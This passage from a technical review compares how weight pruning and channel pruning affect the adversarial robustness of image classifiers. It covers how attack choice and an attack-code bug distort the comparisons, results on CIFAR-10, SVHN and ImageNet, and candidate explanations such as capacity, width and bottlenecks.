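Under ten-step PGD, HARP's network appears slightly more robust than the dense one and 7 points more robust than BCS-P's. Under AutoAttack, it is 5.7 points less robust than the dense network and 6.8 points less robust than BCS-P's. AutoPGD accounts for 14 of the 21 points that HARP loses. It maximises the same loss as ordinary PGD, so ordinary PGD mostly missed perturbations that a better search of that loss can find. PGD overstated HARP's robustness by 13.9 points more than BCS-P's, which is larger than most of the gaps between weight and filter pruning in the AutoAttack benchmark. All these networks are weight-pruned, so the results cannot show whether PGD favours weight or filter pruning, but they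 show that a PGD comparison on SVHN can rank networks in the wrong order.

AutoAttack measures robust accuracy at one perturbation budget, and the ranking of methods can change with the budget. Piras and colleagues also used HO-FMN, which searches for the smallest perturbation that changes each image's predicted label, so a single run gives robust accuracy at every budget. Among three weight-pruning methods on CIFAR-10, HARP was the most robust at small budgets, FlyingBird usually led only in a narrow range around 8/255, and HYDRA led at larger budgets. FlyingBird's lead in the benchmark therefore depends partly on the conventional choice of 8/255.

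### The ANP-VS error

An error in the attack code can matter more than the choice of attack. ANP-VS (Madaan et al., 2020) prunes channels gradually during adversarial training and tries to keep perturbations from distorting the network's internal features. Madaan et al. reported 88.18% clean and 56.21% robust accuracy for a VGG16 on CIFAR-10 with 2.4 times fewer FLOPs. Zhao and Wressnegger's dense VGG16 had 79.68% clean accuracy and 47.60% under ten-step PGD. A channel-pruned network that beats dense ones by more than eight points on both measures would contradict the usual view of channel pruning.

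Zhao and Wressnegger traced the result to a mismatch in the published code. The code standardises each image by subtracting the mean of its pixel values and dividing by their standard deviation. If an image's pixels are on a scale from 0 to 1, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25, a dark pixel of 0.25 becomes −1 and a white pixel of 1 becomes 2. But the attack clipped its perturbations to the range from 0 to 1, which suits unstandardised pixels, and this produced weaker adversarial examples.

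Standardisation may have weakened the attack in another way. In the example image, a change of 8/255 in standardised units is a change of 2/255 in the original pixel values. If the code applied the usual budget after standardising, the attack could change each pixel by only about a quarter of the intended amount.

Zhao and Wressnegger then trained ANP-VS with both kinds of input and otherwise identical PGD settings:

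| Inputs | Reduction in FLOPs | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, 40-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standardised | 3.56× | 88.34% | 57.33% |
| Scaled from 0 to 1 | 3.82× | 76.30% | 31.10% |

Each row is a different network, so the 26-point drop does not measure how much the faulty attack overstated the robustness of one fixed network. Adversarial training also uses the attack, so the error made training easier too, which probably explains why clean accuracy was 12 points higher with the faulty attack. This experiment did not test the network trained with standardised inputs against a correct attack. That network might score even lower than 31.10%, since it had trained only against weak perturbations.

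Correcting the input scaling reverses how ANP-VS compares with other channel pruning. Robust-ADMM reached 42% accuracy under PGD on a VGG16 with half its filters and about a quarter of its original FLOPs. ANP-VS appeared to beat that by 15 points, but after the correction it falls 11 points short. Zhao and Wressnegger left it out of their comparison of channel-pruning methods.

### Pruning as a defence without adversarial training

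Some researchers argue that pruning by itself makes networks more robust, so adversarial training may be unnecessary. In *On the Effect of Pruning on Adversarial Robustness*, Jordao and Pedrini (2021) reasoned that a smaller network overfits less and should therefore be harder to fool. They trained networks on CIFAR-10, removed filters, whole layers or both, and then fine-tuned for 200 epochs. They used only clean images for both training and fine-tuning.

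The gradient-based attack was the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which computes the gradient once and moves every pixel value by the full budget, here 8/255. Removing 10% of the filters from a ResNet56 raised accuracy under FGSM from 21.60% to 25.28% and clean accuracy by 0.6 points. Five rules for choosing the filters gave gains of 3.0 to 4.3 points. MobileNetV2, a network designed for phones, gained only 0.6 points, and VGG16 lost 2.2 points.

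The gains seem to depend little on which filters are removed. Training the smaller ResNet56 from scratch improved FGSM accuracy by 1.6 or 3.6 points, depending on the number of epochs, so the network could get most or all of the benefit without inheriting any trained weights. In another test, Jordao and Pedrini deleted one filter at a time without retraining. About 80% of the deletions raised FGSM accuracy while lowering clean accuracy by at most one point.

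A single gradient step is also a poor test. The loss can curve sharply within the budget, so the direction that raises it fastest at the original image may be a bad one a few pixel values away. PGD recomputes its direction at every step. In *Domain-Aware Pruning* (Sazdar, Tavassolipour and Hosseini, 2026), an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 kept 65.12% accuracy under FGSM at 8/255 but only 5.66% under ten-step PGD. A four-point improvement under FGSM could easily vanish under the stronger attack, as Piras and colleagues warn in their criticism of Jordao and Pedrini's test.

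Sazdar and colleagues provide better evidence for the claim because they used PGD themselves. They wanted networks to work on unfamiliar kinds of images, such as sketches after training on photographs and paintings. They froze an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 and learned which individual weights to keep, favouring those whose gradients pointed in the same direction for every kind of training image. The table compares the dense network with one that kept 20% of its weights. Both were tested on the same kinds of images they were trained on, from PACS, which has seven classes, and OfficeHome, which has 65.

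| PGD budget | PACS, dense | PACS, 80% sparse | OfficeHome, dense | OfficeHome, 80% sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.98 | 96.19 | 82.03 | 78.33 |
| 0.5/255 | 81.04 | 91.37 | 56.20 | 66.26 |
| 1/255 | 64.98 | 84.98 | 39.20 | 54.62 |
| 2/255 | 35.52 | 69.32 | 19.11 | 34.49 |
| 4/255 | 15.67 | 40.67 | 8.02 | 15.22 |
| 8/255 | 5.66 | 12.41 | 2.54 | 4.13 |

At 2/255, the sparse network was almost twice as accurate as the dense one on both datasets. By 8/255, the advantage had mostly disappeared. The sparse network's 12.41% accuracy on PACS was below the 14% expected from guessing among seven classes, and on unfamiliar kinds of PACS images it did slightly worse than the dense network (4.06% against 4.44%).

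Sazdar and colleagues suggest that the deleted weights were also the ones that small perturbations exploit. This is plausible, but they did not run AutoAttack. Learning the mask took up to 100,000 further steps of minimising the classification loss, which could have made the network more confident. Croce and Hein showed that high confidence shrinks the gradients that PGD follows, so part of the gain at small budgets may be a failure of the attack. Sazdar and colleagues also attacked only the dense network and their own sparse one, so it is unclear whether ordinary magnitude pruning would have the same effect.

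Xia, Tsang and Lau (2023), in *Structured Bayesian Compression for Deep Neural Networks Based on The Turbo-VBI Approach*, compared structured pruning with weight pruning, which neither experiment above did. They used LeNet-5, a small early convolutional network, and Fashion-MNIST, a set of grey images of clothing. Their method, Turbo-VBI, removes whole neurons and pushes the surviving weights into compact blocks. They report that Turbo-VBI and a second structured method resisted FGSM better than two unstructured methods, but the margin was small. At a budget of 0.05, Turbo-VBI lost 72.1% of its accuracy, and the worst unstructured method lost 73.4%. The networks also differed greatly in size. Turbo-VBI kept 1.1% of the weights and the other structured method kept 18%, while the unstructured methods kept 6% and 10%.

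The ranking changed once Xia and colleagues fine-tuned the networks on adversarial examples. The unstructured network that kept 6% of its weights improved most, by 77.3% at a budget of 0.1, compared with 56.3% for Turbo-VBI. They suspect that Turbo-VBI had left too few weights to learn the new task. The results show that a ranking of ordinarily trained networks may not hold after adversarial training, but they do not establish that weight pruning is better, because the other unstructured network improved least.

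Direct tests on adversarially trained networks give little support for channel pruning as a defence. In the AutoAttack benchmark, no filter-pruned CIFAR-10 network was more robust than its dense starting point, where one is listed. Even with half of the filters removed, the losses ranged from 1.7 to 14.9 points. An exception is a ResNet18 on SVHN, whose accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 42.08% to 45.82% after HARP pruned it at a structured rate of 50%. Its dense starting point is the network in the SVHN table above, which scored 57.12% under ten-step PGD, so the pruned network could have appeared less robust if PGD had been the only test.

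## Results on ImageNet and Tiny-ImageNet

Good methods remove 90% of a robust network's weights on CIFAR-10 with little loss in performance, but on ImageNet even weight pruning causes a substantial loss. Zhao and Wressnegger pruned a robust ResNet50 with three methods and attacked the resulting networks at the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255. The dense network came from free adversarial training, a variant that needs less compute because it uses each gradient to update both the weights and the perturbation.

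| Method | Weights removed | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | None | 60.25 | 32.82 | 28.79 |
| HARP | 90% | 55.21 | 27.10 | 22.57 |
| HYDRA | 90% | 49.44 | 23.75 | 19.88 |
| Robust-ADMM | 90% | 35.26 | 14.35 | 11.01 |
| HARP | 99% | 34.62 | 14.67 | 11.24 |
| HYDRA | 99% | 27.00 | 12.23 | 10.09 |
| Robust-ADMM | 99% | 11.41 | 5.15 | 3.69 |

HARP does best at both sparsities, but at 90% sparsity it loses 6.2 points of robust accuracy and 5.0 points of clean accuracy. These losses are 22% of the dense network's robust accuracy and 8% of its clean accuracy. At 99% sparsity, they grow to 61% and 43%. The other two methods also lose a larger share of robust accuracy than of clean accuracy.

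The methods rank in the same order under AutoAttack as under PGD, but some of the gaps are smaller. The dense network keeps 88% of its PGD accuracy under AutoAttack, while the pruned ones keep between 72% and 84%. PGD therefore somewhat overstates the robustness of the pruned networks relative to the dense one, which it did not do on CIFAR-10. At 99% sparsity, HARP leads HYDRA by 2.4 points under PGD but only about 1.2 under AutoAttack, with a standard deviation of about 0.4 points for each method.

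The Robust-ADMM figures probably understate how well the method can perform. Sehwag and colleagues took a ResNet50 with almost the same dense accuracy and removed the smallest 95% of its weights in a single step. The pruned network had 45.0% clean accuracy and 19.6% robust accuracy under 50-step PGD. Robust-ADMM also selects weights by magnitude, but it did much worse with twice as many weights remaining and a weaker attack. One possible cause is that Zhao and Wressnegger shortened pruning to 5 epochs on ImageNet, whereas Robust-ADMM prunes for 100 epochs on CIFAR-10. Five epochs may be too few for a gradual method.

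The short schedule may have lowered HYDRA's accuracy too. Sehwag and colleagues list 90 epochs for the pruning step on ImageNet, and at 99% sparsity they report 31.5% clean accuracy for HYDRA, 4.5 points more than in the later test. Compared with that result, HARP's lead in clean accuracy is 3.1 points instead of 7.6.

### Why ImageNet networks lose more

Sehwag and colleagues used HYDRA and 50-step PGD on both datasets, so their results allow a fairly direct comparison. Each cell shows robust accuracy, then clean accuracy. WRN-28-4 is a Wide-ResNet.

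| Network | Dataset | Dense | 95% of weights removed | 99% of weights removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | CIFAR-10 | 51.9 / 82.7 | 48.7 / 78.9 | 41.7 / 73.2 |
| WRN-28-4 | CIFAR-10 | 57.2 / 85.6 | 54.2 / 82.7 | 47.3 / 75.6 |
| ResNet50 | ImageNet | 32.0 / 60.2 | 21.4 / 47.1 | 13.0 / 31.5 |

At 95% sparsity, the CIFAR-10 networks lose 5% to 6% of their robust accuracy and the ImageNet network loses a third. With HARP at 90% sparsity, robust accuracy under ten-step PGD rose slightly on CIFAR-10, from 50.21% to 50.94% for VGG16 and from 53.33% to 53.46% for ResNet18, but fell by 5.7 points on ImageNet.

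The most likely reason is that the ImageNet network has less capacity to spare. ResNet50 has 25.5 million weights and this VGG16 has 15.3 million, so the ImageNet network has 1.7 times as many weights to separate a hundred times as many classes. Results on CIFAR-10 also suggest that spare capacity matters. Removing 90% of the weights with HYDRA reduced robust accuracy by 2.0 points for WRN-28-4, but by only 0.3 points for the much wider WRN-28-10. Class count and capacity may not explain the whole difference, however, because the ImageNet experiments also used a smaller perturbation budget and a different form of adversarial training, and the CIFAR-10 networks had 500,000 extra training images.

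Pruning gradually did not help much. Sehwag and colleagues repeated magnitude pruning on ImageNet in 20 steps instead of one. Robust accuracy rose from 19.6% to 19.9% at 95% sparsity but fell from 9.8% to 8.4% at 99%.

Some of the new errors are confusions between a few plausible classes. Top-5 robust accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the true label is among the network's five highest-scoring classes, falls from 61.1% to 46.6% at 95% sparsity. This is a relative loss of about a quarter, compared with a third for top-1 robust accuracy.

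The loss on ImageNet makes weight pruning hard to justify on a GPU. If the timings reported by Tuteja and colleagues hold for ResNet50, pruning weights with HARP loses six points of robust accuracy in exchange for a smaller file and very little speedup.

### Layer rates that help on CIFAR-10 and hurt on ImageNet

Zhao and Wressnegger tried replacing HYDRA's use of the same pruning rate for every layer with rates from two formulas, LAMP and ERK. ERK uses only each layer's dimensions and prunes larger layers more heavily.

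On CIFAR-10, the LAMP and ERK formulas both improved HYDRA. At 99% sparsity, LAMP raised HYDRA's accuracy under ten-step PGD from 45.84% to 50.07% on ResNet18 and from 41.47% to 47.96% on VGG16. ERK raised it to 49.17% on ResNet18 and 45.05% on VGG16. On ImageNet, however, both formulas made HYDRA worse. Each cell in the table shows accuracy under AutoAttack, then clean accuracy.

| Layer rates | 90% of weights removed | 99% of weights removed |
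|---|---|---|
| Equal | 19.76 / 49.08 | 10.01 / 27.88 |
| ERK | 17.42 / 44.69 | 8.64 / 24.38 |
| LAMP | 16.95 / 44.43 | 7.78 / 22.57 |

HARP learns unequal pruning rates across layers and beats HYDRA on ImageNet, so unequal rates are not harmful in themselves. Zhao and Wressnegger attribute the difference between HARP and methods such as ERK and LAMP to how many weights each layer keeps. ERK and LAMP leave roughly similar numbers of weights in every layer, whereas HARP keeps more in the early layers and in the final layer, which turns features into class scores. HARP therefore preserves more information about the input and the output.

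ERK could have opposite effects on the two datasets because the final layers differ in size. It keeps a number of weights proportional to the sum of a layer's dimensions, not to their product. The final layer of a CIFAR-10 ResNet18 has 512 inputs and ten classes, or 5,120 weights. At 99% sparsity, equal rates keep 51 of them, about five per class, while ERK would keep them all. The final layer of ResNet50 on ImageNet has 2,048 inputs and 1,000 classes, or about two million weights. ERK would keep about 0.7% of these, less than the 1% that equal rates keep. Sehwag and colleagues chose equal rates for HYDRA partly to avoid pruning large fully connected layers too heavily.

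However, the drop from 1% to 0.7% looks too small to explain the whole loss. By the same formula, the 3 × 3 convolutions in ResNet50's last stage keep only about 0.2% of their weights, compared with about 0.5% for most of the corresponding convolutions in ResNet18, so some of the damage may occur there. Zhao and Wressnegger did not test their explanation, for example by protecting the final layer and leaving the other rates unchanged. They also changed both the architecture and the dataset, so the formulas may work poorly for ResNet50 on any dataset.

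### Both patterns on Tiny-ImageNet

Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes and 64 × 64 pixel images. Kundu and colleagues used it to test both modes of DNR on VGG16. They attacked the networks with FGSM and seven-step PGD, both at 8/255.

| Version | Weights left | Channels left | Clean | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 100% | 100% | 50.91 | 18.19 | 13.87 |
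| Weights removed | 4.8% | 98.5% | 51.71 | 18.21 | 14.46 |
| Channels removed | 69% | 74% | 51.09 | 17.92 | 13.54 |

Both pruned networks stay within a point of the dense one on every measure, but the weight-pruned network is 20.6 times smaller and the channel-pruned one only 1.45 times smaller. These figures compare how far each method can shrink the network without a noticeable loss, not accuracy at equal size. The comparison may understate channel pruning, because Kundu and colleagues report no heavier channel pruning on Tiny-ImageNet and so do not show where its accuracy starts to fall. On CIFAR-10, they found that channel pruning without a noticeable loss reached about a tenth of the compression that weight pruning did.

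Channel pruning, however, gives the larger estimated speedup. Weight pruning deleted 95% of the weights but emptied only 1.5% of the channels, so ordinary software can skip almost no computation. For versions of the same VGG16 trained without the adversarial loss, Kundu and colleagues estimate that weight pruning made the network 1.01 times as fast with an 11.6-fold reduction in weights, while channel pruning made it 1.53 times as fast with only a 1.74-fold reduction.

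Weight pruning at 95% sparsity greatly reduces robustness on ImageNet but not on Tiny-ImageNet, where the dense network resists only 13.87% of the attacks and so has little robustness to lose. Kundu and colleagues also selected each network by its clean accuracy on the test images, which makes small differences in robust accuracy unreliable. Zhao and Wressnegger ran HARP at the same 20.6-fold compression and got 15.84% accuracy under PGD, 1.4 points higher than DNR, and 50.35% on clean images, 1.4 points lower.

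*Adaptive Pruning with Module Robustness Sensitivity* (Bai, Tabia and Santos-Rodríguez, 2024) removed channels from a larger network, ResNet-50, but did not test weight pruning. Its method removes fewer channels from layers where small weight changes raise the adversarial loss most. The table shows its results on Tiny-ImageNet with channels ranked by a gradient-based estimate of each channel's effect on the loss.

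| Pruning and fine-tuning | FLOPs removed | Clean | PGD | FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, no pruning | 0% | 62.40 | 9.28 | 12.88 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 74.8% | 57.01 | 7.46 | 10.09 |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | 74.8% | 57.52 | 21.30 | 26.64 |
| Sensitivity-based layer rates, adversarial fine-tuning | 72.6% | 59.63 | 25.26 | 28.53 |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | 84.0% | 55.55 | 19.32 | 24.34 |
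| Sensitivity-based layer rates, adversarial fine-tuning | 88.8% | 55.96 | 20.82 | 25.32 |

The pruned networks with adversarial fine-tuning are more than twice as robust as the dense one, but pruning does not explain the difference. The dense network's 9.28% under PGD suggests that it had only ordinary training, and the pruned network with ordinary fine-tuning is even less robust. To measure how much channel pruning reduces robustness, Bai and colleagues would have needed a dense network with the same adversarial fine-tuning.

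With sensitivity-based layer rates, cutting the remaining FLOPs from 27% to 11% of the original lowered robust accuracy by 4.4 points and clean accuracy by 3.7. Heavier channel pruning therefore reduces robustness on Tiny-ImageNet too, although these figures don't show how much robustness was lost by removing the first 73% of FLOPs.

The two papers' PGD results are not comparable. Bai and colleagues give 8/255 as their general attack budget, but they label the attack in another Tiny-ImageNet experiment "PGD-2", which appears to mean 2/255. If they used the smaller budget here too, their attack was far weaker than that of Kundu and colleagues.

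### Channel pruning on full ImageNet

None of these four papers reports a channel-pruned robust network on full ImageNet, so none compares weight and channel pruning there at matched size, FLOPs or running time. Zhao and Wressnegger tested channel or filter pruning only on CIFAR-10, as did Sehwag et al., while Kundu et al. and Bai et al. tested it on nothing larger than Tiny-ImageNet. Bai et al. also pruned MobileViT, a small network that combines convolutions with transformer layers, but only on the CIFAR datasets and SVHN.

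The gaps between channel and weight pruning on CIFAR-10 are a poor guide to those on ImageNet. Weight pruning loses far more accuracy on ImageNet, and per-layer pruning rates that help on one dataset hurt on the other. The gap might widen on ImageNet because the network has fewer redundant channels, or narrow because weight pruning loses so much there.

Dense ImageNet networks of different widths could indirectly indicate how channel pruning affects robustness, because removing channels leaves a narrower dense network. The comparison would require the same adversarial training at every width. It would also assume that a narrow network trained from scratch does as well as one pruned from a wider network. In the 2019 experiments on CIFAR-10, the robust accuracies of two such half-width VGG16 networks were within half a point of each other.

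Narrow dense models may be poor substitutes for pruned ones at higher compression. On MNIST, Ye and colleagues' smallest network learned almost nothing from adversarial training unless they pruned it from a wider one. Sehwag and colleagues saw a similar effect with weight pruning on CIFAR-10. A VGG16 with 99% of its weights removed before training reached 24.6% robust accuracy, compared with 41.7% when HYDRA pruned it from a trained dense network. Results from narrow dense models would probably underestimate the robust accuracy of heavily pruned ones. They would also miss any benefit from removing more channels in some layers than in others.

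## Why removing channels costs robustness earlier

As compression increases, channel pruning lowers robust accuracy sooner than weight pruning does. Kundu and colleagues found that it also lowers clean accuracy sooner, so the cause may not be specific to robustness. Several causes are plausible, and more than one may contribute, but they would have different effects that experiments can test.

### Damage before fine-tuning

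Sehwag and colleagues tested the networks without fine-tuning to measure the damage from magnitude pruning alone. The table gives the share removed when accuracy had fallen by 5% of its original value. CIFAR-large is a small convolutional network trained for verified robustness. The last column converts filters into weights, assuming every layer loses the same share of filters.

| Network and measure | Weights removed | Filters removed | Weights lost with those filters |
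|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, robust accuracy | 49% | 28% | 48% |
| VGG16, clean accuracy | 59% | 34% | 56% |
| CIFAR-large, verified and clean accuracy | 49% | 49% | 74% |

Filter pruning seems to reduce robustness much earlier than weight pruning largely because the two are counted in different units. VGG16 starts to lose robustness when 28% of its filters or 49% of its weights are removed, but removing 28% of the filters deletes almost the same number of weights. On CIFAR-large, filter pruning can even delete far more weights than weight pruning before causing the same loss of robustness.

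The damage at this stage also depends heavily on how the mask was chosen. In the HYDRA experiments, Sehwag and colleagues learned a mask that removed half the weights of an adversarially trained VGG16. Without fine-tuning, robust accuracy fell only from 51.9% to 51.4%.

Early damage also doesn't have to last. Zhao and Wressnegger started HARP's search for a weight mask from equal layer rates and from ERK and LAMP rates. The equal rates caused a dramatic initial drop, but the difference had largely vanished after one epoch. At 99% sparsity, the three ResNet18 networks ended with 50.36%, 50.43% and 50.33% accuracy under PGD. However, HARP can restore deleted weights during the search, and filters may recover more slowly. The case that early damage is a cause would be stronger if two filter masks of equal size, one initially more harmful, still differed after long fine-tuning.

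### Fewer masks to choose from

Take a layer with four filters, each with one weight for each of four input channels, and delete half of its 16 weights. A free choice of weights allows 12,870 masks, a 2:4 pattern allows 1,296, and deleting two whole input channels allows six. Every channel mask here is also a 2:4 mask, because it keeps two of the four weights in each filter. The lowest robust training loss under 2:4 therefore falls between those of free and channel masks:

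$$\min_{\text{free}} L \;\le\; \min_{2:4} L \;\le\; \min_{\text{channel}} L$$

The order still holds if fine-tuning finds the best weights for every mask, but the three values could be nearly equal.

HYDRA gives a rough idea of how much robustness improves with a better choice of what to prune. When Sehwag and colleagues removed 99% of VGG16's weights, using learned scores instead of magnitudes to choose them raised robust accuracy from 34.1% to 41.7%. When they removed 90% of its filters, which leaves about as many weights, learned scores raised it only from 16.4% to 16.7%. Learned scores apparently help little when they can only keep or delete whole filters. But both filter-pruned networks also had under 20% clean accuracy, so they may have failed for a reason unrelated to which filters they kept.

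In *Achieving Adversarial Robustness via Sparsity*, Wang, Liao and colleagues (2020) report an experiment that points to a reason. They removed 90% of the filters in each layer of a VGG16 and retrained it adversarially. They also trained a network of the same shape from random weights. Because every layer lost the same fraction of its filters, the shape doesn't depend on which filters were removed, so the network trained from random weights retains nothing of that choice.

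Keeping the filters with the largest weights had no advantage over starting from random weights. The random start reached 42.39% robust accuracy under 100-step PGD, compared with 41.20% for the inherited filters, and its clean accuracy was almost five points higher. When Wang and colleagues removed individual weights instead, the inherited weights almost always beat random ones.

This fits a narrower version of the mask argument, in which a mask over individual weights can preserve a useful part of the trained network, while whole filters may be too coarse for that. It isn't a general rule, since on MNIST Ye and colleagues' smallest network became robust only when they pruned it from a wider one. A decisive test would use a network small enough to train under every filter mask and every weight mask. If the best filter mask matched the best weight mask, the smaller number of filter masks could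 not be why removing channels reduces robustness earlier.

### Capacity and width

Removing channels reduces the number of weights and also makes each layer narrower. Robustness could depend on either.

There is fairly clear evidence that learning to be robust takes more weights than learning to classify clean images. Sehwag and colleagues trained VGG4, a network with 0.46 million weights, from scratch at different sparsities. At 75% sparsity, the adversarially trained network kept 0.74 of the dense network's robust accuracy at a perturbation budget of 8/255 and 0.79 at 2/255, while the network with ordinary training kept 0.92 of its dense counterpart's clean accuracy. Because the robust and clean figures come from differently trained networks, they do not show that robust accuracy falls faster than clean accuracy within one network.

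The same pattern appears in larger networks pruned after training. After HYDRA removed 99% of the weights, an ordinarily trained VGG16 kept 95% of its clean accuracy, while an adversarially trained one kept 89% of its clean accuracy and 80% of its robust accuracy.

Those masks removed individual weights and left the layers at their full nominal width, so none of this is evidence about width. In *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020) varied the width itself. They measured robust accuracy and also perturbation stability, which is the share of images whose prediction an attack cannot change, whether that prediction is right or wrong.

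The dense models were Wide-ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 with TRADES, whose parameter λ, usually 6, sets the strength of its penalty. The attack was 20-step PGD at 8/255.

| Width factor | Clean, λ = 6 | Stability, λ = 6 | Robust, λ = 6 | Robust, best λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84.90 | 67.25 | 54.18 | 56.43 (λ = 18) |
| 5 | 84.44 | 68.27 | 54.45 | 55.61 (λ = 12) |
| 1 | 76.26 | 69.33 | 47.81 | 48.01 (λ = 9) |

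Going from width 10 to width 5 halves the channels and removes about three quarters of the weights. Robustness does not drop at the usual λ, and it drops by 0.8 points when λ is tuned for each width. Going from width 5 to width 1 lowers robustness by 7.6 points. Filter pruning with Robust-ADMM follows a similar curve, with small losses at first and steep ones later.

The narrow networks' predictions were slightly harder to change, but these networks were less robust because they misclassified more unperturbed images. Wu and colleagues attribute the lower stability of wide networks to a larger local Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the loss can change near an image. For very wide networks whose weights stay close to their initial values, they prove an upper bound on this constant that grows with the square root of the width. The bound alone does not show that the constant grows, but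 their estimates of it during training also rose with width.

Most filter-pruned networks also lose robustness mainly because they lose clean accuracy. At full width, the ResNet of Ye and colleagues kept its prediction under attack on 60% of the images it classified correctly. At a sixteenth of the width, the share was 59%, so lost clean accuracy explains nearly all of its lost robustness. The ordinary ResNet-18 of Li and colleagues is an exception, since its share fell from 63% to 53% when they removed 70% of the channels.

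The best λ also depends on the network's width. λ = 18 was best for width 10, but at width 1 it gave robust accuracy one point lower and clean accuracy 3.7 points lower than λ = 9. Fine-tuning with the dense network's λ may therefore put channel pruning at a disadvantage, because only channel pruning makes the network narrower.

When a wide sparse network and a narrow dense one of about the same size are both trained from scratch, the wide one is not more robust, which suggests that width itself is not essential. Sehwag and colleagues' VGG16 with 99% of its weights removed before training reached 24.6% robust accuracy, while the narrow VGG16 that Wang and colleagues trained from random weights reached 42.39% with roughly as many convolutional weights. The two papers used different training data and slightly different attacks, but these are unlikely to explain an 18-point gap, especially as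 the sparse network had extra training images. Robust-ADMM's nearly equal results for the two patterns at 1% of the weights are further evidence against width as a separate cause. Weight pruning's advantage seems to come from what it inherits from the trained network, not from the width it preserves.

### Lost features and concentrated sensitivity

Another possibility is that whole channels mix features that resist attack with features that do not. A linear classifier is enough to show the effect. Suppose it classifies an image $x$ correctly when $w \cdot x$ is positive, and an attacker can move each feature by up to $\epsilon$. The worst attack moves every feature against the sign of its weight, which leaves the margin

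$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} w \cdot (x+\delta) = w \cdot x - \epsilon \|w\|_1$$

where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the weights' magnitudes. Let $w = (1, 1, 1)$, $x = (1, 0.5, 0.1)$ and $\epsilon = 0.2$.

| Features kept | Clean score | Margin under attack | Largest budget survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.53 |
| First and second | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.75 |
| First and third | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.55 |
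| Second and third | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.30 |

The third feature adds 0.1 to the clean score, but an attacker can subtract 0.2 through it. Dropping it lowers the clean score but raises the margin from 1.0 to 1.1. Dropping the second feature lowers the margin from 1.0 to 0.7, because that feature adds 0.5 and an attacker can subtract only 0.2 through it. Dropping a feature raises the margin when the feature adds less to the clean score than an attacker can subtract through it.

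Suppose the first and third features belong to one channel and the second to another. Weight pruning can drop the third feature alone and reach a margin of 1.1. Channel pruning must either keep the first and third together, for a margin of 0.7, or keep only the second, for 0.3. If the first and second features shared a channel instead, channel pruning would also reach 1.1. The extra loss of robustness from channel pruning therefore depends on how much the trained network mixes strong and fragile features within its channels.

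The margin is an imperfect measure of lost robustness, because doubling all the weights doubles the margin without changing any decision. The last column, $w \cdot x / \|w\|_1$, does not depend on scale. By that measure, dropping the second feature makes the classifier very slightly more robust, and only dropping the first clearly makes it less robust. The example also covers only one image, and a feature that is fragile for one image may determine how another is classified.

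Some pruning methods are designed to use these differences. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness of Compressed Deep Learning Models* (2023) describes one by Lim and colleagues that removes the filters whose deletion changes the network's output least, and another by Li and colleagues that removes the neurons most sensitive to adversarial perturbations. Such methods should help a lot if the main problem is that channels are ranked poorly, but only a little if it is that strong and fragile weights share channels. When Sehwag and colleagues removed half of VGG16's filters, choosing them by HYDRA's learned scores instead of by magnitude gained 3.3 points, but the network still ended 13 points below the dense one.

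In a deep network, the earlier layers can amplify a perturbation before it reaches a given feature. Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025), in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, derive a bound for two-class networks that resembles the linear margin:

$$\text{adversarial loss} \;\le\; \text{clean loss} + \epsilon\, \hat{L}\, \|C\|_1$$

$C$ contains the final layer's weights, and $\hat{L}$ is an upper limit on how much the earlier layers can amplify a change. Barsbey and colleagues show that this limit grows when a few filters hold most of a layer's weight.

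A small layer with four inputs and four outputs illustrates why. Four of its weights are 1 and the rest are zero. If each output has one nonzero weight, moving every input by $\epsilon$ moves each output by $\epsilon$. If all four nonzero weights belong to one output, that output moves by $4\epsilon$. The number of nonzero weights and their total size are the same in both cases, but the concentrated layer has an output that is four times as sensitive. The concentrated layer isn't necessarily worse in practice, because a later layer that adds up the four separate outputs would also produce a change of $4\epsilon$.

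Barsbey and colleagues trained models with a penalty that concentrates weight in fewer filters. Robust accuracy fell as they increased the penalty. This happened with a ResNet18 trained normally on CIFAR-10, and also under adversarial training in which half of each batch was adversarial. They found the same effect in transformers.

However, most of these networks were compressible but not yet pruned, and the main experiments do not compare filter pruning with weight pruning at equal size. When Barsbey and colleagues removed filters from adversarially trained networks, the one trained with the penalty, which concentrates weight in a few filters, started out less robust but kept its accuracy better as pruning increased.

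Concentrated sensitivity is compatible with Wu and colleagues' finding that narrow dense networks are more stable, because a wide layer dominated by a few filters differs from a narrow layer whose filters all matter. After pruning and retraining, the remaining filters may contribute evenly again. If concentrated sensitivity explained most of the loss, a filter-pruned network should lose a growing share of its correct predictions under attack. This happens in Li and colleagues' ResNet-18 but not in Ye and colleagues' ResNet. Measuring the amplification in filter-pruned and weight-pruned networks of equal size would test this explanation more directly.

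### Bottlenecks from equal layer rates

Many methods remove the same share of every layer, which can leave too little in a small but important one. VGG16's first layer has 64 filters and 1,728 weights. Removing 90% of the filters leaves about six, so later layers receive information about the image through only six feature maps. Removing 90% of the individual weights instead leaves about 173, which can be spread over all 64 filters.

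Weight pruning can create bottlenecks too. Zhao and Wressnegger ran BCS-P, the method that samples connections during training, at 99.9% sparsity. It left only two of those 1,728 weights, and the network's accuracy fell to 10%, no better than guessing. When BCS-P started from LAMP's layer rates, the same VGG16 reached 30.34% robust accuracy.

Zhao and Wressnegger also tested how much the rates matter compared with the choice of weights. They let HARP learn only the layer rates, only the importance scores, or both. The table gives VGG16's accuracy under ten-step PGD on CIFAR-10.

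| What HARP learned | 99% of weights removed | 99.9% of weights removed |
|---|---|---|
| Layer rates only | 46.74 | 28.02 |
| Scores only, equal rates | 39.80 | 34.03 |
| Both | 48.71 | 37.36 |

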